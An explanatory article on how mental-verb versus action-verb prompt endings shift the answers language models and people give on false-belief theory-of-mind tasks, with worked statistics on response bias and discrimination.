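# How direct and indirect prompts change the beliefs that language models attribute to characters

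## The false belief task and two ways of asking about a belief

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word. There are two ways to test what such a model takes a character to believe. A direct prompt names the mental state and stops just before the last word, as in "Sean thinks the book is in the ...". An indirect prompt describes what the character does, as in "Sean goes to get the book from the ...". People generally look for things where they believe them to be, so the same word should complete both sentences. Language models often complete them differently, and people sometimes do too. This is a problem for tests that use such stories to find out whether a model can keep track of other people's beliefs, because the result may depend on the verb in the prompt.

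### Maxi's chocolate

In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs and desires, to oneself and other people (Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues, 2022, *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks Begin to Find True ...*). Belief attribution is one part of this ability. It means saying or implying what another agent believes, whether or not the belief is true.

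A true belief is a poor test of whether a child understands beliefs. If Maxi correctly believes that his chocolate is in the blue cupboard, a child with no notion of belief will still answer correctly by reporting where the chocolate is. Maxi's belief has to be false for the answer to show whether the child relied on the belief or the fact.

The false belief task tests whether a child understands that someone else can hold a false belief. In the version that the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green one. When Maxi comes back, the child listening to the story must point to the place where he will look. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both of the stories they heard, while 57 percent of the four- to six-year-olds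 and 86 percent of the six- to nine-year-olds did, according to the abstract reproduced on the *Theory of Mind* page of PsychTable, an online catalogue of proposed psychological adaptations. In *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) pooled 178 studies and found that children up to about three years and five months did worse than chance. With two places to choose from, that means they systematically picked the one where the object really was, rather than guessing.

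The first version of the false belief task already used an indirect question. Wimmer and Perner asked children where Maxi would look, which is a question about behaviour and contains no word for a mental state. The experimenter then inferred from the child's prediction what belief the child had attributed to Maxi.

Developmental psychologists have mostly treated the wordings as interchangeable. Schidelko and colleagues note that experimenters sometimes ask where Maxi will look and sometimes where he believes his chocolate is. Wellman and colleagues tested whether the choice matters, using 362 experimental conditions in which children judged someone else's false belief. They sorted the conditions by whether the question was about where the character would look or about what the character would think, say or know, and found no significant difference (p = 0.11). The studies also differed in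 other ways, so the comparison could have missed a small effect. The verb does matter much to language models, though nothing in this comparison would lead one to expect it.

Bloom and German (2000) point out that, besides understanding belief, a child who hears the Maxi story has to follow two characters, realise that one of them could not have seen the switch, and remember both where the chocolate was and where it is now. Experimenters therefore pair the task with a true-belief control, in which Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate. The rest of the story is the same, but Maxi now knows the chocolate is in the green cupboard and will look there. Schidelko and colleagues explain that researchers devised the control for young children who failed the false-belief version, to rule out that they had failed because they could not follow the story.

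With language models, the control serves a different purpose, which is to expose a model that ignores what the character saw. A model that answered "the old place" to every story would get every false-belief story right and every true-belief control wrong. Giving one answer whatever the character saw is a response bias. If that answer is what the reader knows to be true, as with the three-year-olds, it is a reality bias. The quantity of interest is discrimination, which is the rate of old-place answers in false-belief stories minus the rate in true-belief controls. A model that always names the old place scores 100 percent minus 100 percent, or zero. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) similarly argue that a score on false-belief stories alone is weak evidence of ability, because real ability requires the flexibility to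 get both kinds of story right.

### A book, a box and a basket

Much of the evidence about wording comes from a set of stories that Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote for *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, which compared people with GPT-3, a model that OpenAI has since retired. They wanted to know how much of the human ability to attribute beliefs a learner could learn from language alone. They wrote new stories so that none could have appeared in GPT-3's training text.

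In one of them, Sean finishes reading, puts his book in a box and takes a sweater out of a basket. Anna comes in. In the false-belief version, Sean goes to the kitchen, and while he is gone Anna moves the book from the box to the basket. In the true-belief version, he watches her move it before going to the kitchen. In both versions he comes back wanting to read more, and the passage ends with one of two unfinished sentences.

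| | "Sean thinks the book is in the ..." | "Sean goes to get the book from the ..." |
|---|---|---|
| **False belief** (Sean is away when Anna moves the book) | box | box |
| **True belief** (Sean watches Anna move the book) | basket | basket |

Trott and colleagues call the box, where Sean first put the book, the Start location, and the basket, where the book actually is by the end of the story, the End location. The correct answer is Start in false-belief stories and End in the controls, whichever way the prompt ends.

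There are 12 such scenarios, each with its own characters, object and pair of places. Each scenario has 16 versions because the experimenters varied four things, each with two options: whether the character sees the move, which ending the passage has, which location the story mentions first, and which it mentions last. That makes 192 passages, with 48 in each cell of the table above.

A design that always mentioned the locations in the same order could produce a false result. Suppose every story had Anna move the book "from the box to the basket", so that the basket always came last. A model that didn't understand the plot and just repeated the most recent place name would pass every true-belief control and fail every false-belief story, so its results would look exactly like a three-year-old's. Kouwenhoven and colleagues, who reuse the passages, illustrate the balancing with another scenario.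 Ed comes home, puts his keys in the hall and leaves his bag in the study; in half the versions he leaves the bag first. Later Seana moves the keys "from the hall to the study" or, in the other half, "to the study from the hall". The bag is there only so that the study is mentioned before the keys are moved there, which makes each location appear exactly twice. The sweater in Sean's story does the same for the basket.

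Balancing doesn't remove such a habit, but it spreads the effect evenly over the conditions. A model that repeats the last place name would be right half the time in each one. The precaution was worth taking because GPT-3 did lean towards the Start location when the story mentioned it first.

The figure of 192 slightly overstates the variety of the design, because it comes from only 12 stories, all with the same plot. A model that had memorized the plot would know it for every story. The stories have also been public for some years, so a newer model could have trained on them. Kouwenhoven and colleagues looked for traces of them in the training data of the OLMo models, which is public, and found none. Nobody outside the company can run the same check on a model whose training data is secret.

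### Reading an answer off a model

The people in the study by Trott and colleagues read one passage each and typed a single word. A model offers something richer, because it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The experimenter can look up the probability of "box" and the probability of "basket" and see which is higher. The usual way of putting the comparison into one number is the log-odds:

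log-odds = log p(Start) − log p(End)

The log-odds are positive when the model gives the Start location a higher probability than the End location, negative when it gives the End location the higher probability, and zero when the two probabilities are equal. A correct model has positive log-odds in false-belief stories and negative log-odds in true-belief controls.

The following numbers are invented to show what the measure can detect. The two probabilities in each row add up to less than one because the model always assigns some probability to other words, such as "kitchen" or "living".

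| Story | Ending | p(box) | p(basket) | Log-odds | Higher word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | thinks | 0.60 | 0.15 | +1.39 | box (right) |
| True belief | thinks | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.41 | basket (right) |
| False belief | goes to get | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.69 | basket (wrong) |
| True belief | goes to get | 0.05 | 0.60 | −2.48 | basket (right) |

In the top row "box" is four times as probable as "basket", and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. This imaginary model answers both stories correctly with "thinks" but only one with "goes to get". Letting Sean watch the move lowers the log-odds by about 1.8 under either ending, so the model responds equally strongly to what Sean saw in both cases. Changing "thinks" to "goes to get" shifts the log-odds by about 2.1 towards the basket in both stories, which is enough to make one of the four answers wrong. The lower score is therefore not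 good evidence that the model understands Sean's beliefs only when the prompt mentions them. Accuracy can change because response bias changes, even if sensitivity to the character's knowledge stays the same. A count of right answers can't separate the two unless false-belief and true-belief stories are counted separately, and even then it doesn't show how close each answer was to flipping.

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a location takes up several tokens, Trott and colleagues add the tokens' log probabilities. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also correct for words that begin alike, so that they don't count the probability of "hallway" toward "hall".

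Researchers can instead let the model write an answer and then read it. This is closer to what the human participants did, and it is the only option when a company does not release its model's probabilities. It also allows answers other than the two places. Trott and colleagues tried both methods on GPT-3 and got similar results. The model was right on 74.5 percent of passages when they compared the probabilities of the two words, and on 73.4 percent when they took the single most probable word.

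The type of model also matters. A base model has learned only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on requests and suitable replies, so that it answers a question instead of adding more questions. A reasoning model has been trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested all three types and scored them by the probabilities of the two location words. This method compares the endings fairly, but it doesn't let a reasoning model write out its steps, so it may underestimate how well such a model does in ordinary use.

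### Four things that "direct" and "indirect" can mean

Direct elicitation uses a prompt that names the character's mental state, with a word such as "thinks", "believes" or "aware". Indirect elicitation uses a prompt about the character's behaviour, and the experimenter infers from the model's response which belief it attributed to the character. In published work, researchers more often call the first "explicit" and the second "implicit" or "applied", but they have used those words for at least four different contrasts.

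The two endings used in the 192 passages differ mainly in their verbs. Trott and colleagues label the "thinks" ending Explicit and the "goes to get" ending Implicit, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues keep these labels. The text before the last sentence can be identical, so the comparison is well controlled, though not perfectly. Sean can only "get the book from the basket" if the book is in the basket, so the behavioural ending may hint faintly at where the book is. "Looks for the book in the basket" gives no such hint, and *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases the indirect ending that way when describing the same passages. A difference between the two columns of the table could come from "thinks", from "get", or from both.

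The endings also differ in how many inferences they require. To complete "Sean thinks", a reader has to work out what Sean believes from what he saw. To complete "Sean goes to get", the reader also has to combine that belief with a desire to predict an action. The extra step is short in these stories, because the text has just mentioned that Sean wants to read. It can be much longer in other tests, where the model has to use a character's ignorance to make a prediction that the story never spells out. The term "applied" fits tests that require this extra step. Yuling Gu and colleagues contrast "explicit" inference with "implicit" application in the title of their 2024 benchmark *SimpleToM*, where "application" refers to using a belief to reach a further conclusion. A model could fail such a test because it never worked out the belief, or because it worked out the belief but didn't use it.

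Prompts also differ in the form of the answer. In another scenario, David stores wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. For instruction-tuned models, Trott and colleagues in 2026 tried a version that replaced the unfinished sentence with a question, "Where does David think the wine is?", and measured the location word in the reply. Only the format changed, with the verb and the inference kept the same, and average accuracy moved from 59.4 to 62 percent. Other formats include yes-or-no questions and likelihood ratings, and any of these formats can be used with or without a mental verb.

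"Implicit" has a different meaning in research on infants, where it refers to the form of the response. An implicit task has no question, and the experimenter records where a baby looks, or for how long, as events unfold. Any task with a spoken question counts as explicit, even if the question is about behaviour. Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010) use the term "elicited-response" for tasks with a direct question to the child about someone's mistaken belief, and their example is the question of where Sally will look for her marble. *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* likewise describes Wimmer and Perner's question as explicit. The same sentence about where someone will look is therefore explicit to a developmental psychologist and implicit in the papers on language models. The long dispute over whether infants' looking reveals an early grasp of false belief does not carry over to prompts such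 as "goes to get the book from the ...".

In all of these contrasts, the model comments on Sean from outside the story. It could also be part of the story. Suppose a software agent has a record of Anna moving the book to the basket while Sean was out of the room, and Sean asks it to have a household robot fetch his book from the box. Nobody has asked the agent what Sean thinks or will do next. It has to infer that his request rests on a false belief, then send the robot to the basket or tell him the book has moved. Predicting what a mistaken person will do and helping that person both depend on the belief, but they call for different outputs. The correct prediction is that Sean will go to the box, but a robot sent there would not find the book.

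## Why "thinks" can suggest that a belief is false

In a direct prompt, "thinks" signals that a belief will follow. It may also suggest that the belief is false, because a writer who considered it true could often have written "knows" instead.

### What "knows" takes for granted

"Alex knows that Bo left" implies that Bo left, and so does its denial, "Alex doesn't know that Bo left". Most implications don't survive negation. For example, "Alex owns a red car" implies that Alex owns a car, but "Alex doesn't own a red car" does not. An implication that survives negation is a presupposition, something the speaker treats as already settled instead of asserting it. Verbs like "know", which presuppose the truth of what follows, are called factive. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* lists them among the standard sources of presuppositions and credits the linguists Paul and Carol Kiparsky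 (1970).

"Think" is a non-factive verb, so a speaker who says or denies that Alex thinks Bo left is not committed to the claim that Bo left. *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023) points out that non-factive verbs don't imply that what follows is false either. If "thinks" suggests that a belief is false, the suggestion must come from something other than the verb's literal meaning.

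The two kinds of verb differ less sharply than the negation test suggests. Sander (2025), in *A Puzzle About Anti-Factives*, describes an experiment by Judith Degen and Judith Tonhauser, who showed people sentences such as "Melissa knows that Danny ate the last cupcake, but he didn't" and asked whether they were contradictory. Most people said yes, but fewer did when the verb was "reveal" or "admit". Sander concludes that verbs vary in how strongly they commit a speaker to the truth of what follows.

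### From "not settled" to "not true"

The hint of falsity comes from comparing what the speaker said with what the speaker could have said. With p standing for the content of the belief, the reasoning goes like this:

1. "Alex thinks that p" and "Alex knows that p" both attribute the belief to Alex, but only "knows" presupposes p.
2. Cooperative speakers use the wording with the stronger presupposition whenever that presupposition is satisfied.
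3. A speaker who says "thinks" therefore doesn't treat p as settled between speaker and hearer.
4. If the hearer would have taken the speaker's word for p, the speaker could have said "knows" even though p was news. Since the speaker didn't, the speaker doesn't believe p.
5. If the speaker has a definite opinion about p, that opinion must be that p is false. If the speaker is also well informed, p is false.

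Linguists call the rule in step 2 Maximize Presupposition and trace it to Irene Heim's 1991 work. It explains why "Mary believes that 2+2=4", an example from *Presuppositional implicatures* (Rouillard and Schwarz, 2018), sounds odd. The rule also applies to sentences without a mental verb. "A father of the victim arrived at the scene" suggests that the victim has more than one father, because the speaker said "a father" instead of "the father".

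Step 3 gives only a weak result. In Sauerland's *Implicated Presuppositions* (2008), "John believes that 313 is prime" suggests only that the speaker doesn't take for granted that 313 is prime. The linguist Emmanuel Chemla (2008) argued that some sentences suggest more, and added step 4 to explain why. In his example, "John believes that I have a sister" strongly suggests that the speaker has no sister, because nearly everyone knows whether they have one and a hearer would believe what the speaker said about it. This suggestion that a belief is false is called an anti-presupposition.

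Linguists disagree about why step 2 holds, but the step doesn't depend on which explanation is right. Philippe Schlenker (2012) argued that it needs no separate rule, because a presupposition can convey new information and speakers ought to be informative anyway. Rouillard and Schwarz reply with cases in which the speaker has no new information to give. Suppose you tell me that John has just said Mary is pregnant, and I answer, "John believes that Mary is pregnant." I seem to doubt that she is, even though I'm no authority on the subject.

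Step 4 has a more serious problem. Rouillard and Schwarz find that "John believes that Mary has a sister" doesn't suggest that she has none, though step 4 implies that it should, since a hearer would normally accept a speaker's word that she has one. Their evidence is that a hearer can object "Hey, wait a minute! You don't have a sister?" to Chemla's sentence, but the same objection about Mary sounds strange. They conclude that the speaker must also be a reliable source on p for the sentence to suggest that p is false. Even Chemla's sentence doesn't suggest this if the speaker is an orphan who has only heard a rumour about a sister in the adoption papers.

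Sander goes further and denies that belief reports generally suggest that the belief is false. "The doctor believes that the patient will not recover" doesn't suggest that the patient will recover. If Sam is an expert on Central American pottery, "Sam believes that this is an Aztec potsherd" is a reason to think it is one. The person holding the belief can be a better authority than the person reporting it, and the report can then suggest that the belief is true.

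Negation causes a further problem. When everyone knows that Tesla designed the Tesla coil, "Kim believes that Tesla designed the Tesla coil" is odd, as step 2 predicts. "Kim does not believe that Tesla designed the Tesla coil" should be equally odd, because the speaker could have said "does not know", which presupposes the same thing. But Alxatib and Ðurović observe in *Neg-raising believe and Maximize Presupposition* that it sounds fine. Their explanation is that people usually take "doesn't believe p" to mean "believes that p is false". "Doesn't know p" has no such reading, so the two negated sentences mean different things and don't compete. Sauerland, by contrast, had thought that the hint of falsity survives negation.

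### What Sean's narrator could have written

Most of these disputes don't affect the story about Sean's book. The narrator has told the reader that Anna moved the book to the basket, so both take its location as known. If the true-belief version ended "Sean thinks the book is in the basket", the sentence would be odd in the same way as the one about Kim and Tesla, because the narrator could have written "knows". "Sean thinks the book is in the box" isn't odd in that way, because the book isn't in the box, so the narrator couldn't have written "knows". A reader who has reached "Sean thinks the book is in the ..." therefore has some reason to expect "box".

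For "thinks" to have an effect in these passages, only steps 1 to 3 need to hold. The reader already knows from the story which location is false, so the verb only helps them guess which location the narrator is about to name. Objections to the stronger steps therefore don't count against such an effect.

The hint favours the box whether or not Sean saw the move, so it should raise the log-odds in both kinds of story. This response bias would improve accuracy in false-belief stories and reduce it in true-belief controls. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found this pattern across the 17 models they tested, and Trott and colleagues found in 2026 that "thinks" also biases people towards the Start location.

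A model could behave this way without reasoning about the narrator's choices. Trott and colleagues suggest that the hint may be a convention that a model can learn from text. If "X thinks P" often appears where P is doubtful or false, the model could learn to associate the two, provided it also keeps track of whether P is true. Such an association would have many exceptions, such as Sander's doctor and pottery expert.

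The hint that the belief is false should also be weaker when the writer had little choice of verb. A writer who asks "Where does Sean think the book is?" could not naturally use "know" instead. An experimenter also can't use "Sean knows the book is in the ..." in a fair test, because "knows" would reveal that the answer is the true location. Readers who recognise the passage as a test therefore have some reason to ignore the hint. This lack of choice may partly explain why studies of children, which ask questions, show no clear difference between "think" and "look".

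### Other verbs and other speakers

If this explanation is right, changing the verb or the speaker should change the answers. The predictions below follow from the derivation, and most still need testing.

"Sean **knows** the book is in the ..." should favour the basket. But in the false-belief story the sentence has no good ending, because "basket" implies that Sean knows where the book is, and "box" presupposes that the book is in the box when it isn't. Some readers may still accept "box", because people sometimes use "know" from a character's point of view. Sander cites "Everyone knew that stress caused ulcers", written about a time before doctors found that bacteria cause them.

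"Believes" should behave like "thinks", since linguists developed the argument with "believe". "Assumes" is harder to predict. It lacks the presupposition of "knows", so it should lead models to favour the box, but it also implies that Sean has little evidence, which doesn't fit someone who watched Anna move the book. If models strongly favour the box in the true-belief story, either property could be the reason. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that researchers try both verbs next.

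"Is sure" is more useful because it expresses high confidence without presupposing truth. If "thinks" favours the box because it lacks the presupposition of "knows", then "is sure" should favour the box too. If "thinks" favours it because it sounds hesitant, "is sure" should have little effect. Readers don't seem to need a single matching verb to compare a phrase with "knows", since Alxatib and Ðurović find the same oddness in "Kim is of the opinion that Tesla designed the Tesla coil".

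With "I think", the speaker and the believer are the same person, so someone who says "I think the book is in the basket" can't be suggesting that it's elsewhere. Chemla's theory predicts that the sentence instead suggests that the speaker doesn't expect to be taken at their word. Rouillard and Schwarz consider that too strong, and hear only an admission that the speaker isn't a reliable source. If the story ended with Sean saying aloud, "I think the book is in the ...", the narrator would be quoting Sean's choice of verb, and most of the tendency to choose the box should disappear. If a model still favoured the box just as strongly, that would suggest a crude association with the word "think".

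Whether "thinks" suggests a false belief also depends on what the narrator knows. Sauerland notes that a speaker can properly say "John believes that Mary is cheating on him" without knowing whether she is. If the narrator of Sean's story were a neighbour who never learned where the book ended up, "thinks" would not help predict which place comes next.

Some languages have verbs that suggest that a belief is false much more strongly than "thinks" does, such as Mandarin *yǐwéi*, roughly "to be under the impression". Sander cites a meta-analysis in which Chinese children did better on false-belief tasks when the question used such verbs than when it used more neutral ones. This fits the idea that a verb can hint at the correct answer, but false-belief stories alone can't show whether the verb also leads to wrong answers when a belief is true.

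### The rival explanation: Sally and Anne

"Thinks" might instead affect a model's answer by cueing a familiar plot. In the best-known false belief task, a doll called Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, so Sally still thinks it is where she left it. Many books and articles repeat this story. A model trained on enough of them might complete "thinks the book is in the ..." with the original location whenever one character has moved another's belongings, even if it hasn't learned that "thinks" suggests error.

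Kouwenhoven and colleagues take this possibility seriously. The 192 passages closely follow the Sally-Anne format, so a model that never saw them could still have learned the format from other versions. The researchers think that the learned plot and the meaning of "think" probably both contribute. The two explanations agree about the standard passages, so separating them requires different prompts or different training:

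| Change | If "thinks" suggests falsity | If "thinks" recalls the plot |
|---|---|---|
| A story about something else, such as closing times: "Alex thinks the shop closes at ..." | Pull towards the false answer | No pull |
| "Anna thinks the book is in the ..." | Pull towards the box | No pull, if the model has learned whose belief is false |
| "Sean will look for the book in the ..." | No such pull | Pull towards the box |
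| Sean says, "I think the book is in the ..." | Little or no pull | Pull towards the box |
| A model trained on text without false belief stories | Pull remains | Pull disappears |

The plot explanation does not easily account for the "will look for" test. The classic question is where Sally will look for her marble, so a prompt about looking should evoke the story at least as well as one about thinking. The training experiment that Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose would be the most decisive test, but it would be expensive. They have also shifted a model's answers by adding or subtracting the difference between its internal states for the two endings. This result can't settle the question, because that difference would include any association between "thinks" and the Sally-Anne plot.

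In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) changed the last sentence of each of the 192 passages to name the character who moved the object. This character always knows where the object is, so the End location is always correct. But when the sentence used "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 gave the Start location the higher probability. We would expect this mistake if "thinks" suggests to the model that a belief is false. A model that had learned the plot properly would not make it, because the character who moves the object is never the one who is wrong.

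Another result from the same test fits the plot explanation better. The model favoured the Start location more when the other character had a false belief, which should not affect what Anna believes. Rivière and colleagues describe this as interference. The model seems to have applied the story's usual answer to the wrong person. The verb probably explains some of the effect, but a loosely learned plot could still account for part of it.

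### Is "goes to get" neutral?

The wording "goes to get the book from the ...", which the argument has so far treated as a baseline, may itself hint at where the book is. A narrator who knows that the book is in the basket might hesitate to write "Sean goes to get the book from the box", since Sean can't get it there, even if that is where he is heading. This favours the basket, but only weakly, because "goes to get" describes an intention that may fail. The effect would be opposite to that of "thinks", which favours the box by suggesting that Sean's belief is false.

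Comparing only these two endings can't separate their effects. Suppose a neutral ending would give log-odds of *m*. If "thinks" adds *t* and "goes to get" subtracts *g*, the two endings give *m + t* and *m − g*, and the difference is *t + g*. The shift of about 2.1 in the earlier invented example could come from any combination of *t* and *g*. The human data have the same limitation, because the participants also saw only these two endings.

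"Looks for the book in the ..." avoids the problem with "get" but may also be biased. People look for things when they aren't sure where those things are, so "Sean looks for the book in the basket" is a slightly strange description of someone who has just watched Anna put it there. In true-belief controls, the prompt could therefore favour the box.

Rivière and colleagues also used plain statements of fact, such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the ...". These contain no mental verb and no search, so they can test whether a model can identify the object's true location. This matters because "thinks" can steer a model away from that location only if the model can identify it. But these statements can't serve as the neutral ending, because the right answer is the same whatever the character saw.

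"According to Sean, the book is in the ..." prompts for the belief without using a mental verb, but writers often use "according to" to distance themselves from a claim. "Wanting to read, Sean walks over to the ..." might be better, because the completion depends on Sean's belief and doesn't indicate whether the book is there. But Sean could have other reasons to go to a basket that had his sweater in it.

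Using several endings would be safer. If "walks over to", "looks for" and "goes to get" all give similar log-odds and "thinks" gives higher ones, then "thinks" causes the difference. If "thinks" and "walks over to" give similar log-odds and only "goes to get" gives lower ones, then "get" causes it.

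## How much the verb changes models' and people's answers

Most of what researchers know about the size of the verb's effect comes from three studies of the 192 passages. In all three, both models and people favour the Start location more after "thinks" than after "goes to get". It is much less clear whether the verb also changes how well a model distinguishes false-belief stories from their controls, and accuracy scores don't separate these two effects.

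### GPT-3 and 613 readers

When Trott and colleagues tested GPT-3 in 2022, it was 74.5 percent accurate, compared with 82.7 percent for people. The verb had a large effect on the model. They estimated that changing "thinks" to "goes to get" lowered the log-odds of the Start location by 2.93, which divides the ratio of p(box) to p(basket) by about 19 (e^2.93). For comparison, mentioning the Start location first raised the log-odds by 1.32, a factor of less than four.

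GPT-3 also responded to what the character saw. Under both endings, its log-odds were lower when the character had watched the move, as they should be. But the difference between the two kinds of story was 2.57 larger under "goes to get" than under "thinks", the opposite of what one might expect if a word like "thinks" prompted the model to consider beliefs. Equivalently, the verb's effect was 2.57 larger in true-belief controls than in false-belief stories, so "thinks" did not simply add a fixed amount in both.

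The human score warrants more caution than the model's because it depends on which participants are counted. Trott and colleagues recruited 1,156 people online and kept 613. After completing the sentence, each person had to say where the object was at the start and end of the story, and 513 people got at least one of these wrong. The researchers also dropped 13 non-native English speakers and 17 people who had completed the sentence with a third location. With everyone included, accuracy was 55.8 percent. Dropping only the answers that named neither location would have given 73.1 percent, slightly below GPT-3.

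The researchers had fixed their criteria in advance, and three quarters of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither of the two locations, which suggests that many participants hadn't really read the story. The 613 participants are therefore probably the better guide to how an attentive reader answers. Still, the eight-point gap between people and GPT-3 is less certain than it looks, because it compares filtered people with an unfiltered model. GPT-3 answered both check questions correctly on only 86 percent of passages. Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, reused these data as one of six tests and acknowledged that attention checks may inflate human scores.

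### Forty-one open models

The verb effect in GPT-3 might have been a quirk of that one model. In 2026 Trott and colleagues repeated the test on 41 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In 14 of them, the log-odds depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move, always in the right direction. The best models, all versions of OLMo 2 13B, matched GPT-3's accuracy of 74.5 percent, but the average over all 41 was 56.4 percent, not far above guessing.

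People answer with a word, not a probability, so to compare them with models, the researchers reduced each model's output to whichever location was more probable. They then estimated how the odds of a Start answer change when "goes to get" replaces "thinks". The average coefficient was −1.6 for models and −1.02 for people. These coefficients aren't comparable with GPT-3's −2.93. All three are on a log-odds scale, but the averages describe how often an answer occurs across passages, while GPT-3's figure describes probabilities within a passage.

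A coefficient of −1.02 means the odds of a Start answer are about 2.8 times lower with the indirect ending. If readers split evenly between "box" and "basket" after "thinks", about 27 percent would choose "box" after "goes to get".

The median coefficient for models was −1.08, almost the same as the human value, which lay at the 49th percentile of the models. The average makes models look more susceptible than people because of a few extreme values. The coefficients ran from −11.67 to +1.5. A coefficient of −11.67 would mean that the odds fall by a factor of more than 100,000, which is too large a change to measure with 192 passages. A regression of this kind usually produces such a value when one of the endings gets nearly the same answer every time.

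Trott and colleagues describe the effect as a bias towards "the Start (incorrect) location". That location is incorrect only in the sense that the object is no longer there, and it is the right answer in false-belief stories. The bias therefore doesn't necessarily mean that "thinks" causes more mistakes, because it raises scores on the false-belief half of the passages and lowers them on the other half.

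### What the match with people shows

The verb's effect on people falls in the middle of the range for models, so Trott and colleagues conclude that the statistics of language could in principle account for it. But the effect of what the character saw was larger in people than in any of the 41 models, and no model's log-odds could fully predict it. People's sensitivity to what others have seen may therefore depend on something besides language, such as social experience or an innate capacity.

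The first half of this argument shows only that text could be enough. A reader who wonders why the narrator avoided "knows" would give the same answers here as a model that has only learned to associate "thinks" with error, so matching effect sizes in people and models don't show that the cause is the same.

People's rank at the 49th percentile also depends on which models were in the sample. Trott and colleagues found stronger verb effects in larger models, so with fewer small models, people would have ranked among the less susceptible. The human estimate comes from the 613 readers from 2022. Its standard error of 0.27 makes a human effect of zero very unlikely for these stories, but the result still needs repeating with new readers and new stories.

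The second half of the argument concerns what models lack, so better models could more easily weaken it. The researchers tested seven more models in the range of Llama 3 70B. All seven responded to what the character saw and showed the verb effect, but none fully predicted the human answers. The researchers left out the strongest commercial models because they couldn't use models with undisclosed training to test what can be learned from text alone. That choice makes sense given their question, but it leaves open whether any model now matches people on these passages.

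### Why the accuracy lines cross

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models and scored each answer as right or wrong instead of as Start or End. This scoring makes the verb's effect look more dramatic. Models answered more accurately with the direct ending in false-belief stories and with the indirect ending in controls, so the two lines cross on a graph.

Their regression describes the crossover with two coefficients. The indirect ending has a coefficient of −1.11, and the interaction between ending and type of story has a coefficient of 2.07, with a 95 percent credible interval from 1.70 to 2.46. Under the usual way of setting up such a regression, the first number applies to false-belief stories and the second is the adjustment for controls:

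- in false-belief stories, switching to "goes to get" changes the log-odds of a right answer by −1.11
- in true-belief controls, it changes them by −1.11 + 2.07 = +0.96

The paper remarks that indirect endings are consistently harder, but by these numbers that is true only of the false-belief stories.

The two effects have opposite signs because Start is the right answer in the first case and the wrong one in the second. In terms of Start answers, the changes are −1.11 and −0.96, so changing the verb moves answers away from Start by about the same amount whatever the character saw. Both changes are close to the −1.02 that Trott and colleagues found in people, though the regressions differ too much for the exact agreement to mean anything.

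The crossover is good evidence that the verb changes the bias, but a change in bias alone can produce this pattern. Finding out whether the verb also changes discrimination requires looking at a particular model's four accuracies.

### OLMo 2 13B, worked through

Kouwenhoven and colleagues printed those accuracies for the OLMo 2 base models. With 48 passages per cell, the proportions convert directly into counts. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter model:

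| | "goes to get" (indirect) | "thinks" (direct) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in false-belief stories | 26 of 48 (.542) | 45 of 48 (.938) |
| Right answers in true-belief controls | 43 of 48 (.896) | 9 of 48 (.188) |
| Balanced accuracy (average of the two) | .719 | .563 |
| Start answers in false-belief stories | .542 | .938 |
| Start answers in true-belief controls | .104 | .813 |
| Discrimination | .438 | .125 |
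| Start answers overall | .323 | .875 |

This model's score on false-belief stories rises from 54 to 94 percent when the prompt names the belief. Someone who tested it only on those stories would naturally conclude that it understands beliefs quite well but can't yet use them to predict what people do.

When the controls are included, the model did better with the indirect ending: balanced accuracy was higher, and discrimination was more than three times as high. With "thinks", the model also chose the Start location in 39 of the 48 stories in which the character had watched the object leave it. Most of the 94 percent came from a general tendency to answer Start, and the share of Start answers rose from about a third to seven eighths.

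(One sentence in the paper has the direct ending hurting performance on false-belief stories. The printed accuracies show the reverse, and so does the paper's main analysis.)

Rivière and colleagues tested the same model at the end of the first stage of its training and also found that it did only slightly better than chance on false-belief stories with the indirect ending. The low figure of .542 therefore doesn't seem to be peculiar to one laboratory's scoring.

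### Allowing for a strong bias

The bias might be causing the fall in discrimination. If a model answers Start almost every time, both Start rates are close to 1 and can't differ much, however well the model has followed the story. Psychologists have the same problem with people who say "yes" to nearly everything in a hearing or memory test, and they often deal with it by using a measure called d-prime (d′).

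Suppose each passage provides some amount of evidence for the Start location, and the model answers Start whenever the evidence exceeds a fixed cutoff. The amount varies between passages along a bell curve, and its average is higher for false-belief stories than for controls. d′ is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(Start rate in false-belief stories) − z(Start rate in controls)

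The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. It gives 0 for .50, about 1 for .84 and about −1 for .16. Lowering the cutoff raises both Start rates, but if the assumptions hold it leaves d′ unchanged. For the 13B model:

- "goes to get": z(.542) − z(.104) = 0.105 − (−1.258) = 1.36
- "thinks": z(.938) − z(.813) = 1.534 − 0.887 = 0.65

So even after this allowance for bias, the model separated the two kinds of story about half as well with "thinks". For this model, the verb seems both to add a strong bias towards Start and to weaken the influence of what the character saw. GPT-3's log-odds showed the same pattern.

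This pattern doesn't hold across the rest of the OLMo 2 family. The values below are derived from the accuracies that Kouwenhoven and colleagues report, with the indirect ending first in each pair.

| Model | Start answers overall | Discrimination | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | .240 → .271 | .021 → .042 | 0.07 → 0.13 |
| 7B | .021 → .438 | .042 → .250 | undefined → 0.65 |
| 13B | .323 → .875 | .438 → .125 | 1.36 → 0.65 |
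| 32B | .542 → .813 | .583 → .333 | 1.64 → 1.66 |

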